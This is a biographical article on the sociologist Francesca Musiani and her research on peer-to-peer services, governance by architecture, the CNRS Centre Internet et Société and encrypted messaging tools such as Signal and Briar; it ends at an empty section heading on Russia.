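# Francesca Musiani: Career, Collaborators and Main Works

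## Training in Paris and the thesis on peer-to-peer services

Francesca Musiani is an Italian sociologist of technology and a research professor (*directrice de recherche*) at the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS). She studies how the technical design of networks distributes power among users, companies and states. She co-founded and directs the CNRS's Centre Internet et Société (CIS), according to *Faculty Ambassador in France*, her profile at the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR).

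### From institutions to plumbing

Musiani studied internet governance from the start, meaning the rules, institutions and technical arrangements by which people run and control the internet. She told Rachel O’Dwyer, in *Women in P2P*, that she chose it for her master's thesis in the first year of the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' discussion meeting on the internet. She then held what she calls the traditional view of governance, which looks mainly at international bodies and expert committees. During her studies she also spent time at the University of California at Santa Barbara and at the University for Peace, a UN-mandated university in Costa Rica, according to the *CV de Francesca Musiani*.

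Her first book, *Cyberhandshakes* (2009), dates from this period. The 150-page book deals with how the internet both complicates and simplifies the settling of disputes. The European Foundation for the Information Society gave it a publication grant. Around the same time she wrote about proposals for an internet bill of rights and, with Claudia Padovani and Elena Pavan, about human rights in the digital age. All of this work is about norms and law and hardly deals with machines.

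Musiani wrote her doctorate at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation (CSI), the sociology laboratory of the engineering school MINES ParisTech (now Mines Paris – PSL). Science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, dispute and use scientific knowledge and technical objects, took shape partly at the CSI, where Michel Callon and Bruno Latour worked. They advised sociologists to study a technology while its makers are still arguing about it, because once it works people stop noticing the choices that went into it. Musiani drew equally on the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who urged her colleagues to study boring things such as standards, wires and settings.

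### The thesis

Musiani completed her thesis in the socio-economics of innovation, *Nains sans géants* ("dwarfs without giants"), in October 2012. Cécile Méadel supervised it, and Valérie Beaudouin, Geoffrey Bowker, Massimiano Bucchi and Laurence Monnoyer-Smith sat on the jury, according to the acknowledgements in the book based on the thesis, also titled *Nains sans géants* (Musiani, 2013).

The giants are companies such as Google, Facebook and Dropbox. Their services follow the client-server model, in which the company's servers hold the resources and users' machines request them. The dwarfs are the users' machines. In a peer-to-peer network, they supply the storage, computing or bandwidth in place of a central server, so every machine both provides and requests resources. Most people knew peer-to-peer through Napster, the 1999 file-sharing program, and associated it with piracy. Musiani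 deliberately set file sharing aside to study what happens when developers use the same design for ordinary tasks such as searching, storing files or watching videos.

She used her cases to ask how a decentralised architecture affects the division of responsibility and control and the organisation of the market, and under what conditions such a network can develop on today's internet, where a few large firms carry most of the traffic. She also distinguished "distributed" from "decentralised", which people often use as synonyms. A distributed system spreads its work over many machines but may still gather the results in one centre, so it need not be decentralised. A decentralised system is always distributed.

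For *Nains sans géants*, Musiani (2012) followed the developers of three services, their early users and, more selectively, the political venues that discuss the internet's future. She studied the services on site and online between 2009 and 2011, and read the technical forums where users and developers argued over the design. She called this method a "real-time sociology of innovation". Its risk is that the sociologist does not know whether the service will survive.

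Musiani uses the services' real names in *Network architecture as internet governance* (2013); other articles use pseudonyms. Faroo was a search engine, first German and then British, whose developers distributed its workings across six levels so that no central party could trace a query. Personal data left the user's computer only after the program had encrypted it. But Faroo's developers also promoted its personalised results, which required personal data, and they could reduce the conflict with privacy but not eliminate it.

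Tribler, a video streaming program from the Technical University of Delft, had a similar difficulty. By default, it sent each user's download history to other users to generate recommendations. Users could switch this off, and no company server kept the list. Whether this gave users more privacy depends on whether they would rather hide their history from a company or from strangers.

The remaining service, Wuala, stored files.

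### Wuala: storage on other people's disks

Wuala started in Switzerland in early 2007, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all selling online storage. Musiani explains in detail how the service worked in *Giants, Dwarfs and Decentralized Alternatives to Internet-based Services* (2015), where she calls it Drizzle and its two founders Dietrich and Kurt.

A user installed a program on their own computer. When they saved a file to Wuala, the program encrypted it on that computer, cut it into fragments, duplicated them so that the file would remain available if some machines were off, and sent them over the network. In return, the user made part of their own disk, bandwidth and processor available for other people's fragments. Under this barter system, the more local resources a user contributed, the more of the shared cloud they could use.

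The company also ran its own data centres. Musiani describes the platform as made up mainly of users' disks. Mager, Biersack and Michiardi (2012), in *A measurement study of the Wuala on-line storage service*, inferred Wuala's design from the traffic between its machines. They found that data centres handled the long-term backup, while users' machines kept copies of frequently downloaded files to speed up downloads. A traffic measurement is better evidence of where the files were stored than the developers' own account. Musiani does treat Wuala in her book as a compromise between servers and peers, but it relied more on servers than her description suggests.

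She was most interested in the password. At sign-up, a message told users that the company did not know their password, because it never left their computer, and asked them not to forget it. Dietrich wanted this to strike people the first time they used the system. Users gained privacy because the company could not read their files without the password, but they also took on responsibility for it because the company could not help anyone who lost it.

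The design protected users from the company, but it also spared the company a legal burden. Dietrich explained to Musiani that a firm able to look into its users' accounts has heavier obligations to police their contents, which a start-up can't afford to do. Musiani calls the provider's avoidance of these obligations its "auto-release" from responsibility. It fits an idea she takes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, that groups can use the design of code to reduce their legal burdens.

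Many of the pioneer users were developers, and they objected that Wuala and Faroo kept their source code closed. They saw this as a lack of transparency, even of respect. Their objection was reasonable, because Wuala claimed that it did not even have the technical means to betray its users, and that claim is much harder to trust when nobody outside the company can inspect the program.

Wuala stopped trading disk space in September 2011. A few weeks later, StorageNewsletter's *LaCie Takes Away Storage Trading in Wuala* (2011) reported that LaCie, the disk maker that owned the service, had dropped the feature in a new version. LaCie became part of Seagate in 2012. Computer Weekly's *Cloud storage service Wuala to close down in November* gave 15 November 2015 as the day on which users would lose access and the company would delete any data they had left there.

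Most of the privacy Musiani describes in Wuala came from the password and from encrypting files on the user's computer. A company can offer that encryption and still keep every fragment in its own data centre. The barter decentralised the storage by using other users' disks, and this was the part of the design that the owner removed.

### Architecture as a way of governing

Musiani set out the general argument before finishing the thesis, in *Caring about the plumbing* (2012). The paper opens with a remark by Dan Bricklin, the developer of the VisiCalc spreadsheet, that peer-to-peer is plumbing and most people don't care about plumbing. Musiani grants that this is probably true of people who just want a song, but argues that sociologists should care. A system's architecture consists of its equipment, its protocols and the way its nodes connect. Where a program stores a password, or where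 a download starts and ends, affects who can see what and who is responsible for it, and users are mostly unaware of this.

Before Musiani, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had listed architecture among four things that regulate society, along with law, markets and norms. Barbara van Schewick had shown that the design of the internet's architecture changes the economic conditions for innovation, so firms and policymakers can use architecture much as they use law. Musiani's contribution was to observe this happening in small services, in details as specific as a sign-up form.

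By 2015 Musiani was making a stronger claim. Following Laura DeNardis, an American scholar of internet governance, she argued that technical architecture is itself internet governance, not just an influence on it. She reasoned that governing the internet partly means settling the rights and duties of users, providers and network operators, and that changes in architecture shift those rights and duties, as Wuala's password did. In her view, institutions can seldom undo through negotiation alone what engineers have already built in, so anyone who studies only the institutions will miss much of how the internet is governed.

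She calls this governance by architecture, the use of a technical system's layout to shape what users can do and who controls them. She later developed the related idea of governance by infrastructure, the use of basic components such as domain names for political or economic ends. Governance by architecture deliberately widens the field of internet governance. The usual working definition of that field, from a UN working group in 2005, covers principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that governments, companies and civil society develop together. Musiani notes that this definition won wide acceptance because it includes so much, and that it may be too broad to mark out a field. Citing Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller, she adds that in practice researchers who use the label tend to study a handful of international institutions.

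In 2012 Musiani cautiously described architecture as a core feature of what happens in a service, "even if not necessarily the cause". She also repeated the information scholar Philip Agre's warning that decentralised architectures do not by themselves produce decentralised institutions, and that architecture is politics but no substitute for it. In 2015 she called architecture one of the strongest structuring elements of internet governance, and perhaps the strongest. Her three ethnographies of small services can show that architecture redistributes rights and duties, but they can't rank it against law or money, since she did not set out to compare them. Wuala is also an awkward case for that ranking, because its owner changed the architecture with a software update.

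### When decentralised services recentralise

Wuala went back to central storage and then closed, which raises doubt about whether decentralised services are worth studying as alternatives if they keep centralising or closing.

In an interview with her laboratory, published by the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation as *Francesca Musiani has been awarded the CNIL “Data Processing and Liberties” Thesis Prize*, Musiani described decentralisation accompanied by partial recentralisation, and said that this double movement produces original devices and business models. On this view, hybrids like Wuala are a normal result, and treating them as failed attempts at pure decentralisation misses what is new in them.

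Musiani gives a fuller answer in the foreword to the second edition of *Nains sans géants* (2015), where she concedes that fully peer-to-peer services are rare, bring complications and struggle to find a business model. The giants offer better quality and already have the users, who see little reason to leave a convenient service for one that takes longer to set up. These advantages are hard to overcome in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

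Her remedy is public support, above all from the European Union. She doubts that legislators can write the promotion of such services into law, because the services are so dispersed, but she thinks the EU could help in other ways. It could discourage national bills that obstruct peer-to-peer uses. It could also fund research and prototypes, especially on business models, and explain to citizens that more control over their data means more responsibility for it. She objects to the idea that Europe would gain independence by building large centralised clouds of its own. She argues that this would only move the servers, and that it assumes European intelligence services would respect privacy more than American ones.

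This works better for some of her cases than for others. Tribler was a university project with EU funding, so public money can keep such a project going for a while. It is less clear what a subsidy would have done for Wuala, where a hardware company dropped a feature from its own product. Her account of user inertia explains why people stay with Dropbox, but not why an owner with a working peer-to-peer system would give part of it up.

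The case for governance by architecture still holds up fairly well despite all this. When LaCie ended the barter, users could no longer exchange spare disk space for storage. This change of architecture altered the terms between them and the company, as Musiani says such changes do. But the decision came from the owner, and her later work accounts for ownership. With the legal scholar Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay, she built a typology that rates a platform separately on its technical architecture, its governance, who owns the means of production, who owns the result and how it generates value. A platform can be decentralised in some of these respects and centralised in others. The example she gave O'Dwyer was lending a stranger your sofa, an extremely decentralised practice that people arrange through thoroughly centralised websites. In *Internet alternatifs*, Dulong de Rosnay and Musiani (2015)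 also acknowledge that the internet as a whole risks recentralisation.

### Bitcoin

After the thesis, Musiani applied its argument to Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central company or issuing bank. Its users' computers keep a shared record of payments and check new ones against it. She worked on Bitcoin with Méadel and Alexandre Mallard, a CSI colleague who had read the thesis closely and had worked with both of them on ADAM, a French research project on distributed architectures.

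Their first article, "The Paradoxes of Distributed Trust", appeared in the *Journal of Peer Production* in 2014 and examines how Bitcoin's peer-to-peer architecture relates to its users' confidence in it. The subject is closely linked to Wuala, where a firm asked people to trust it because it could not read their files. Bitcoin has no such firm, which raises the question of what its users' confidence rests on. A French version followed in 2018. That year the three also published "Governing What Wasn't Meant To Be Governed", a chapter that approaches Bitcoin's governance through its controversies, following the CSI practice of studying a technology while people still disagree about it.

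### Fellowships, book and prize

Musiani spent most of 2012–2013 in the United States. She was the Yahoo! Fellow in Residence at Georgetown University's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy in Washington. She was also an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, where she presented the thesis at a seminar in December 2012.

Presses des Mines published the book on 6 June 2013, with a preface by Bowker, who praised it for exploring what it would mean to think about the internet differently. That same week, the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes, and Musiani remembers thinking that she should have covered this in the book.

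The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave Musiani its thesis prize, the Prix Informatique et Libertés, for 2013, the fifth time it had awarded the prize. The CNIL's *Rapport d'activité pour l'année 2013* lists the award under January 2014, and the authority's chair, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, presented it in Paris on 3 February. The prize made the book's 2015 second edition possible, and Musiani used its new foreword to open the book with surveillance and privacy.

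## The CNRS career and the founding of the Centre Internet et Société

Musiani joined the CNRS, France's largest public research organisation, in 2014, the year she received the thesis prize. After her doctorate, she had worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Sorbonne's school for media and digital technology and at the CSI, according to the author's note in her *Internet governance meets STS*. She entered the CNRS as a *chargée de recherche*, the junior of its two ranks for tenured researchers. She translates the title as "associate research professor".

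She spent her first years there at the Institute for Communication Sciences (ISCC) and remained an associate researcher at the CSI. She has taught the sociology of controversies, a CSI speciality, to science communication students and to engineering students in Morocco, according to Internet Policy Review's *Dr Francesca Musiani*.

### Web archives

One of Musiani's main subjects in these years was the web archive, a collection of dated copies of web pages that libraries and researchers keep because the originals change or disappear. In two projects, she studied the governance of such archives, including decisions about which sites to copy, how often to copy them and who may see the copies. Web90 (2014–2017), funded by the French National Research Agency (ANR), dealt with the web of the 1990s. ASAP (2016) came out of a CNRS call for research on terrorist attacks.

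Her most regular collaborator was the historian Valérie Schafer, with whom she had written a book on net neutrality in 2011. The *CV de Francesca Musiani* lists a 2016 article they wrote with Marguerite Borelli, "Negotiating the Web of the Past", and their 2019 handbook chapter on what STS can offer historians of the web. They also published the book *Qu'est-ce qu'une archive du web ?* ("What is a web archive?") in 2019 with Camille Paloque-Bergès and Benjamin Thierry.

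In October 2019 Musiani gave a talk in Lille whose title presents web archiving as an issue of internet governance. This connects fairly clearly to the thesis, since whoever decides where a program stores a password, or how often an archive copies a site, also determines what other people can do later. But the title uses "governance" very broadly, because a library that copies a website doesn't control how anyone uses the internet, only what historians will be able to find out about it.

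### Habilitation and promotion

By the summer of 2024 at the latest, Musiani had her habilitation (HDR) in sociology, the further qualification researchers need to supervise doctorates in France. She signed as *chargée de recherche HDR* in her *Call for Papers, RESET journal*, which invited proposals by 15 July of that year.

In 2026, C&F éditions published a book drawn from Musiani's habilitation. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, an internet engineer, describes its five case studies in *La politique dans les réseaux* (2026): internet governance, the domain name system (which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses), Bitcoin, the messaging app Signal, and Russia. He warned that readers who knew Musiani's articles would find no radical revelations, but was glad to have years of research in one coherent book in French.

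Musiani was promoted to *directrice de recherche*, the senior rank, after that call for papers and by 9 April 2025, when she used the new title in a message about the CIS's online book club (Musiani, 2025). The promotion therefore dates from 2024 or the first months of 2025.

### Why the CNRS created the CIS

The CNRS created the Centre Internet et Société on 1 January 2019, with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay as director and Musiani as deputy director. The *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité CIS* (2024), by Hcéres, the French agency that evaluates public research, explains why. Many French researchers studied the internet's social and political effects, but they were scattered, with one to three in any given institution. The usual French joint unit (UMR), which the CNRS runs with a university, made little sense because no university had enough of these researchers to fill one.

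The founders also wanted a French counterpart to the internet and society centres abroad. More than a hundred of these centres follow the model of Harvard's Berkman Center, where Musiani had been an affiliate.

The Center for Internet and Society uses the name CIS for both a small research unit and the large network that the unit runs, which has caused some confusion. The unit, UPR 2000, belongs to the CNRS alone. It has offices in the rue Pouchet in Paris, its own staff and research contracts, and it hosts some university lecturers on secondment. The network, GDR 2091 "Internet, AI and Society", dates from January 2020. Its members keep their jobs elsewhere and meet in working groups, and people from associations, companies and the public sector can also join.

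The unit grew from four people to 12 in its first four years. Hcéres gives the figure of 12 in its text for 31 December 2022, but its staff table for the same day lists 14, including three on temporary contracts. The network then had 500 members in 17 working groups. CNRS's undated leaflet *Internet, IA et Société* lists more than 650 researchers from 210 organisations, in 18 groups on subjects including surveillance, digital commons and AI in education. By 2025, according to IAMCR, the unit had 16 CNRS staff and the network had more than 700 members.

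The subject matter was wide from the beginning. In its founding announcement, the Center for Internet and Society listed the history of computing, citizen science, infrastructure, AI, data science, censorship and fake news, among other themes. In autumn 2021 the unit regrouped its research under three headings:

- infrastructures, protocols and platforms
- content, information and data
- individuals, relationships and communities

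Most of Musiani's own work falls under the first.

### Dulong de Rosnay and the typology of peer production

Dulong de Rosnay is a CNRS research director with a habilitation in public law. Her subjects include the public domain and digital commons, which are resources, such as free software or Wikipedia, that a community shares and maintains. She and Musiani worked together long before the CIS existed. In 2012 they published an article on the legal and epistemological problems of preserving digital heritage, and in 2013 Musiani reviewed a book on the digital public domain that Dulong de Rosnay co-edited.

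Their typology appeared in the journal *tripleC* in 2016 as "Towards a (De)centralisation-Based Typology of Peer Production". In peer production, many people make or supply something together, usually online, without an employer directing them. The typology rates such projects separately on architecture, governance, ownership and the creation of value.

Wuala, the storage service from Musiani's thesis, had a partly decentralised architecture, but one company owned the program and set the rate at which users could trade disk space for storage. Its governance and ownership were therefore about as centralised as Dropbox's, and anyone who had asked about ownership could have foreseen that this exchange might end.

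The two returned to the subject in 2020, again in *tripleC*, with "Alternatives for the Internet", an article on decentralised architectures and information commons.

### From deputy director to director

Many profiles, including CNRS News' *Francesca Musiani* and the centre's own presentation page, are out of date and still call Musiani deputy director of the CIS. The emails that date her promotion also show that she was still deputy director when she sent the 2024 call for papers and had become director by 9 April 2025.

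The old title is still used partly because Musiani holds a version of it. She directs the unit but remains deputy director of the network, which the CNRS leaflet lists under Dulong de Rosnay's direction. In 2026 she signed *Annual conference of the CNRS Centre for Internet and Society* with both titles.

The change may have mattered less in daily work than on paper. When Musiani stood for IAMCR's governing council in 2024, she wrote in *Francesca Musiani* that she had "co-directed" the centre since 2019. Hcéres likewise names both women as the management team.

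### The evaluation

Hcéres evaluated the CIS for the first time in 2023. A committee of four experts, chaired by Sylvie Leleu-Merviel, interviewed the staff by video on 13 November and published its findings on 7 February 2024.

The committee was impressed by how much such a small unit had done. It counted 41 articles in peer-reviewed journals, four books and 19 chapters, or about two publications per researcher per year, and called the output excellent in quality and quantity. Research contracts had brought in around €1.4 million. The unit did this work during the pandemic, and asbestos removal also closed its offices for eight months.

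The committee also liked the unit's "data sprints", short workshops in which academics and outsiders analyse a body of data together. It gave the CIS credit for work outside academia. CIS sociologists had helped design the interface of Delta Chat, a decentralised encrypted messaging program, and the centre had advised Argentina's Economic and Social Council on AI policy and ethics.

The committee's main criticism was that it could hardly tell the unit's work from the network's. The CIS had described both in the same self-assessment, and its three headings covered so much that they suited a network of 500 people better than a unit of 12. "Internet" had come to mean anything digital. The committee thought the unit looked more like a political body for coordinating French research than a research unit in its own right. It recommended a narrower programme on the regulation of digital exchanges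 and worried about what would happen if the CNRS closed the network or gave it to someone else to run.

Some of this criticism concerns how the CNRS set the centre up. The unit exists largely to run the network, and the committee accepted that France needed such coordination. The worry about dependence is harder to dismiss, because a unit with six permanent CNRS researchers and a single parent institution has few other sources of support. The committee suggested that the CIS might eventually become a joint unit with a university, which its founders had rejected. That could work now that the centre's reputation can attract university staff, but it would need a university with enough people in the field.

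The committee also found that the unit had too few young researchers. It had hosted three doctoral students, only one of whom had defended a thesis. The unit did not belong to a doctoral school, and its potential supervisors had obtained their habilitations late. Musiani's own habilitation helps with the shortage of supervisors but not with the lack of a doctoral school.

The CNRS viewed the centre's identity more favourably. According to Hcéres, the CNRS considered the unit's themes strong and clearly identified. It sent no separate written reply; the pages for the parent institution's comments contain only a letter of 17 January 2024 from Dulong de Rosnay and Musiani.

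They thanked the committee and promised to explain more clearly how the unit and the network divided their work. But they rejected the idea that the unit had no scientific life of its own, pointing to its three monthly seminar series. They added that none of its contracts had come through members of the network. The committee had also noticed a reluctance to coordinate large European projects. They attributed this reluctance to a lack of administrative staff, which new appointments were about to remedy.

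In the letter, the directors also addressed a misunderstanding about the abbreviation "STS". The committee had taken it to stand for computer science and engineering, and had warned that its apparent disappearance was weakening the unit's research on infrastructure. The directors explained that they meant science and technology studies, a field well represented in the unit and part of its identity, and asked for a correction. The published evaluation still has the original wording.

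Despite using the wrong acronym, the committee made a reasonable point when it argued that nobody can study protocols and platforms properly without examining how the technology works. Musiani had said much the same about plumbing in 2012. The unit had tried to take in a researcher from the CNRS's computer science section, but the transfer fell through because the post belonged to a different CNRS institute. The directors would have liked two institutes to oversee the CIS jointly, but had learned that the CNRS was unlikely to allow this and hoped to host interdisciplinary or data science posts instead. The gap therefore seems to result more from the CNRS's internal boundaries than from any loss of interest in the technical side.

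### Journals

Musiani is an academic editor of *Internet Policy Review*, a role she still listed in 2026, and was one of its first authors. The CIS and the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin jointly publish the journal, which is open-access and covers internet regulation.

Musiani sat for years on the editorial board of *RESET*, a French journal of social science research on the internet, but her work for it appears to have ended. She, Anne Bellon and Clément Marquet introduced the part on capitalism and protest in its tenth-anniversary issue, according to RESET's *Release*. Her email signature still included the journal in April 2025. The journal was no longer there when she announced, in *Nuovo libro*, the English edition of her co-edited book on the Russian internet, and it was also missing in 2026.

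### Public and professional roles

She received her first public appointment in 2014, the year she joined the CNRS, and served until 2015 on the National Assembly's *Commission de réflexion sur le droit et les libertés à l'âge du numérique*. This was a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts that considered how the law should protect rights and freedoms in the digital age. She was later a member of the CSA Lab, an expert group attached to what was then the French broadcasting regulator.

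Since 2017 she has been vice-president for research of Internet Society France, the French chapter of an international non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet.

In 2022 she joined the scientific council of ANSSI, France's state cybersecurity agency. The council links the agency to academic research. Musiani helped organise meetings with CNRS computer scientists and colleagues from the Gendarmerie to introduce ANSSI staff to the human side of cybersecurity. The first took place in March 2024, and CNRS's *Rencontres Innov'SHS* (2024) announced another for that November. She was also discussing joint work between the CIS's network and the CNRS network on computer security. This may be an easier way to work with computer scientists, since the unit had trouble recruiting one.

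She has held the most posts in IAMCR, the worldwide association of media and communication researchers. She attended her first IAMCR conference in Mexico in 2009, as a doctoral student, and co-chaired the association's network for emerging scholars from 2012 to 2016. She became vice-chair of the section on communication policy and technology in 2017 and was its co-chair from 2020 to 2023. These dates come from her candidate's statement; her later IAMCR profile simplifies her section posts to a co-chairship from 2017 to 2024. After serving on the finance committee, she was elected to the International Council, the association's governing body.

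### Prizes since 2019

*Qu'est-ce qu'une archive du web ?* earned the OpenEdition Books Select distinction, which comes from the academic platform that published it.

Musiani received three more awards in 2023. The French Foundation for the Social Sciences gave her one of its annual awards, and the Council of Europe gave her a special mention in its Stefano Rodotà Award for work on data protection. The French Circle of Women in Cybersecurity named her Woman Cyber Researcher of the year. IAMCR lists all three without connecting them to particular works. *Concealing for Freedom*, her book with Ksenia Ermoshina on encrypted messaging, had come out the year before.

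## Encrypted messaging and the Russian internet: work with Ksenia Ermoshina and Benjamin Loveluck

Ksenia Ermoshina, who wrote *Concealing for Freedom* with Musiani, also took her doctorate at MINES ParisTech. She studies censorship, surveillance and digital threats to journalists, especially in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. She has worked with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates such threats, and she joined the CNRS in October 2019. Benjamin Loveluck, a sociologist at the engineering school Télécom Paris, joined Musiani and Ermoshina for the work on Russia. He had already written a political history of the internet, *Réseaux, libertés et contrôle* (2015).

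Musiani and Ermoshina interviewed people who could be arrested if a message leaked, whereas Musiani's thesis had dealt with people who wanted online storage or a more private search engine.

### Encryption and the NEXTLEAP project

A messaging company can encrypt messages on its own servers, but then it holds the keys and can read the messages or hand them to the police. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the company can't read it. The company may still see metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

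The Snowden leaks of 2013 made this kind of encryption a political issue. From 2016 to 2018 the European Union funded NEXTLEAP, a project to design protocols (the rules by which programs exchange data) for private communication. Ermoshina and Musiani were its sociologists, alongside three computer science teams, a research centre and a software firm. The two recall in *Concealing for Freedom* (2022) that they wanted to study developers, but their colleagues told them to focus on users. In software projects, the person without a technical job usually checks whether people can use the product.

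Musiani and Ermoshina surveyed 30 encrypted email and messaging programs, then interviewed 63 developers, users and digital security trainers between autumn 2016 and late summer 2018. They met some users at training events in Ukraine and Russia, where the risks were high, and others in France, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom, where the risks were low. Users from Egypt, Turkey, Kenya and Iran could not have spoken freely at home, so they interviewed them at international conferences in March 2017. They also asked some people to draw the adversary they feared.

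They found many of the developers through the computer scientists' contacts, and many of the users at security trainings, where people care about encryption more than most. The interviews are good evidence of the range of needs and arguments in the field, but not of how common each one is. The researchers were also close to some of the competitors. Holger Krekel, the lead developer of the messaging program Delta Chat, had belonged to the NEXTLEAP team, and one of the two authors worked as a usability researcher for a messaging application. They disclose these ties and call their work embedded research. Their position got them into meetings that outsiders rarely see, but it makes them less than neutral about Signal and its rivals.

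### Whom users fear

Designers of secure software start from a threat model, a description of who might attack the user and how. In "Hiding from Whom?" (2018), Ermoshina and Musiani compared the threat models of developers, trainers and users ranging from people who feel they have nothing to hide to people in war zones. They concluded that no tool is secure in general, because a tool's value depends on the adversary. Bortzmeyer (2020), in *Se cacher de qui ?*, agreed with them that it is too simple to tell people to use end-to-end encryption and consider themselves safe.

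In the book they call risk "relational", meaning that it depends on whom a person talks to and in what role. The same woman may be a journalist, an activist and a daughter, and may want a different tool for each role. Some users keep these roles separate so that an attacker who gains access to one learns little about the others.

In the interviews, privacy enthusiasts in Austria, Germany and France objected to Signal because it depended on Google's services, while trainers in Ukraine were more relaxed about big companies. Ermoshina and Musiani report in the book's chapter on Signal, *Centralised architectures as informal standards for ‘control by design’*, that one trainer told people who already had WhatsApp to stay with it once it had end-to-end encryption. Their contacts already used it, and an activist with WhatsApp on the phone looks like everybody else. An app made for activists can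 give its owner away when the police search the phone, however good its encryption is.

Developers often misjudge what users know and need. *Can Johnny Build a Protocol?* (2017), which Ermoshina and Musiani wrote with the NEXTLEAP researcher Harry Halpin, warned that even activists at high risk often don't understand the choices that protocol designers make for them. The problem was still evident in *User Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Untraceability in Messaging Platforms* (2025), where many participants thought that "untraceable" messaging would hide the sender and the recipient from each other, when the protocols actually hide both from an outsider watching the network.

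### Signal, Briar and Conversations

The middle chapters of *Concealing for Freedom* compare tools by their architecture, and so return to the subject of Musiani's thesis, governance by architecture.

Signal is the centralised case. One organisation writes the app and runs the servers, so it can correct a flaw for everyone at once. Its lead developer, Moxie Marlinspike, argued in a 2016 blog post that nobody could build a competitive messenger any other way, because services with many independent operators change too slowly. This control left users and other developers with less independence. In 2015 volunteers launched LibreSignal, a version without Google's components. Marlinspike objected to their using Signal's name and servers, and they stopped in November 2016. Three months later Signal itself could run without Google's services.

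Critics also disliked Signal's use of phone numbers as identifiers, because anyone able to watch the server's traffic could work out much of who was talking to whom. Phone numbers carry another risk. In April 2016, a phone company stopped delivering text messages to two opposition activists in Moscow, and the police intercepted the login codes for their accounts on Telegram, another centralised messenger. In 2024 Signal introduced usernames, which let people write to each other without exchanging numbers, though it still required a number at registration.

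The peer-to-peer case is Briar. Its lead developer, Michael Rogers, had worked on the file-sharing program LimeWire, and in 2009 Iranian journalists asked the LimeWire team whether protesters could use it to communicate. LimeWire wasn't safe enough, so Rogers sketched a new tool. Briar sends messages directly between phones through Tor, a network of volunteers' machines that hides where traffic comes from, or over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi when the government has shut the internet down. No server holds any metadata, and the developers don't know how many people use the app. But the phone has to stay connected, which drains the battery, and someone who loses it loses all their contacts and messages, a harsher version of the problem with Wuala's password.

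In a federated system, many independent servers exchange messages through a shared protocol, as email servers do. Conversations, an Android app, works this way, and one developer wrote about 95 per cent of it. Ermoshina and Musiani explain in *Federation*, their chapter on such tools, that supporters of federation value being able to leave a server they dislike and still reach the same people from another. Someone who leaves Signal has to persuade their friends to leave too. Supporters of federation also reject Marlinspike's claim that it is inherently slow. One developer blamed a lack of money, since a volunteer with two spare hours a week can't keep up with five full-time programmers.

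Federation, however, spreads metadata over many servers rather than eliminating it, and few of the high-risk users who worried about central collection realised that these servers could collect it too. Ermoshina and Musiani are right not to name a single best option, since Briar suits a protester during a shutdown much better than someone with an old phone who wants to keep years of family messages.

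### How the Signal protocol became a standard

The Signal protocol, the encryption method used in the Signal app, has spread much further than the app. Engineers usually agree on internet standards by discussing a written specification in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In *Standardising by running code*, Ermoshina and Musiani (2019) explain how the protocol became a standard in practice without going through such a body.

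The Signal protocol solved known problems with earlier encryption tools. PGP, a 1991 system for encrypting email, gives each user a long-term private key, and anyone who steals that key can read the user's old messages. OTR, released in 2004 for instant messaging, uses fresh keys for each conversation, but its early versions required both people to be online at the same time. Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin kept OTR's short-lived keys and removed this restriction. Each phone uploads a supply of public keys to the server in advance, so a sender can encrypt a first message while the recipient's phone is off. The two phones then keep replacing their keys as the conversation continues, a procedure called the Double Ratchet. Someone who steals the current key can't use it to read earlier messages, and usually loses access to later ones once the phones have exchanged new keys.

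Cryptographers examined the protocol and found only minor flaws. WhatsApp finished introducing it in April 2016, and Facebook Messenger and Google Allo offered it as an option. Wire, a messenger by former Skype developers, used its own variant. Matrix, a federated system, reused parts of it, and so did OMEMO, an encryption method that Conversations and other federated apps share. Ermoshina and Musiani call this "de facto standardisation". Developers reuse what they see working, and once enough of them have done so, a newcomer needs a good reason to choose anything else.

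Several of the developers they interviewed preferred it this way. Rogers thought the IETF had become slower and more adversarial as companies and money moved in. Others wanted to keep changing their code and thought a formal standard could come later.

Signal's developers also had a commercial reason to wait. They published the code, but its licence made it hard to use in closed commercial products, and for years they offered little documentation, so companies that wanted the protocol had to pay for permission or expertise. Wire's chief technology officer, Alan Duric, told the researchers that he had offered Marlinspike money to review Wire's version and that Marlinspike had asked for 1.5 million. Duric, who was a party to the dispute, said that each side threatened or took legal action and then dropped it. The lead developer of Matrix also described a commercial motive, saying that Signal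 put off a specification to keep its flexibility and the value of its intellectual property. A draft came out in 2016, after pressure from other developers.

The article draws mainly on six interviews with developers of apps built on the Signal protocol, a small sample for a claim about a whole field. But the list of adopters is public, and an engineer outside the study describes the same process. Alec Muffett, who worked on encrypted messaging at a large company, recalls that some managers wanted something simpler, but the engineers refused to invent their own cryptography, adopted the code library that WhatsApp was using, and brought in people from Signal as advisers.

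The book is less reliable on why WhatsApp adopted encryption. Ermoshina and Musiani quote Peter Sunde, a developer of a rival app, who saw the move as a business decision. They add that WhatsApp introduced encryption and then sold itself to Facebook at a higher price. But Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, well before the encryption was complete.

The term "standard" can also mislead here, because people expect a standard to let different products work together, as it does with email. The spread of the Signal protocol gave many apps similar cryptography, but a Wire user still couldn't write to a Signal user. Ermoshina and Musiani mention developers' complaints about such "silos". Their case shows that engineers agreed on good practice, which is a more limited achievement than interoperability.

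They ended the article by asking whether the era of formal standards was over for encrypted messaging, though they had already noted an effort to write a common standard, Messaging Layer Security (MLS), that drew on lessons from the Double Ratchet and older protocols. The era was not over, and the IETF has since published MLS, which it designed for group messaging, as RFC 9420. Running code therefore came before the formal standard, much as Rogers had recommended. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Playbook for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging Interoperability*, engineers are also working on specifications that would let separate messengers exchange messages, though Matrix had not settled which encryption protocols it would support.

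### Russia and the ResisTIC project

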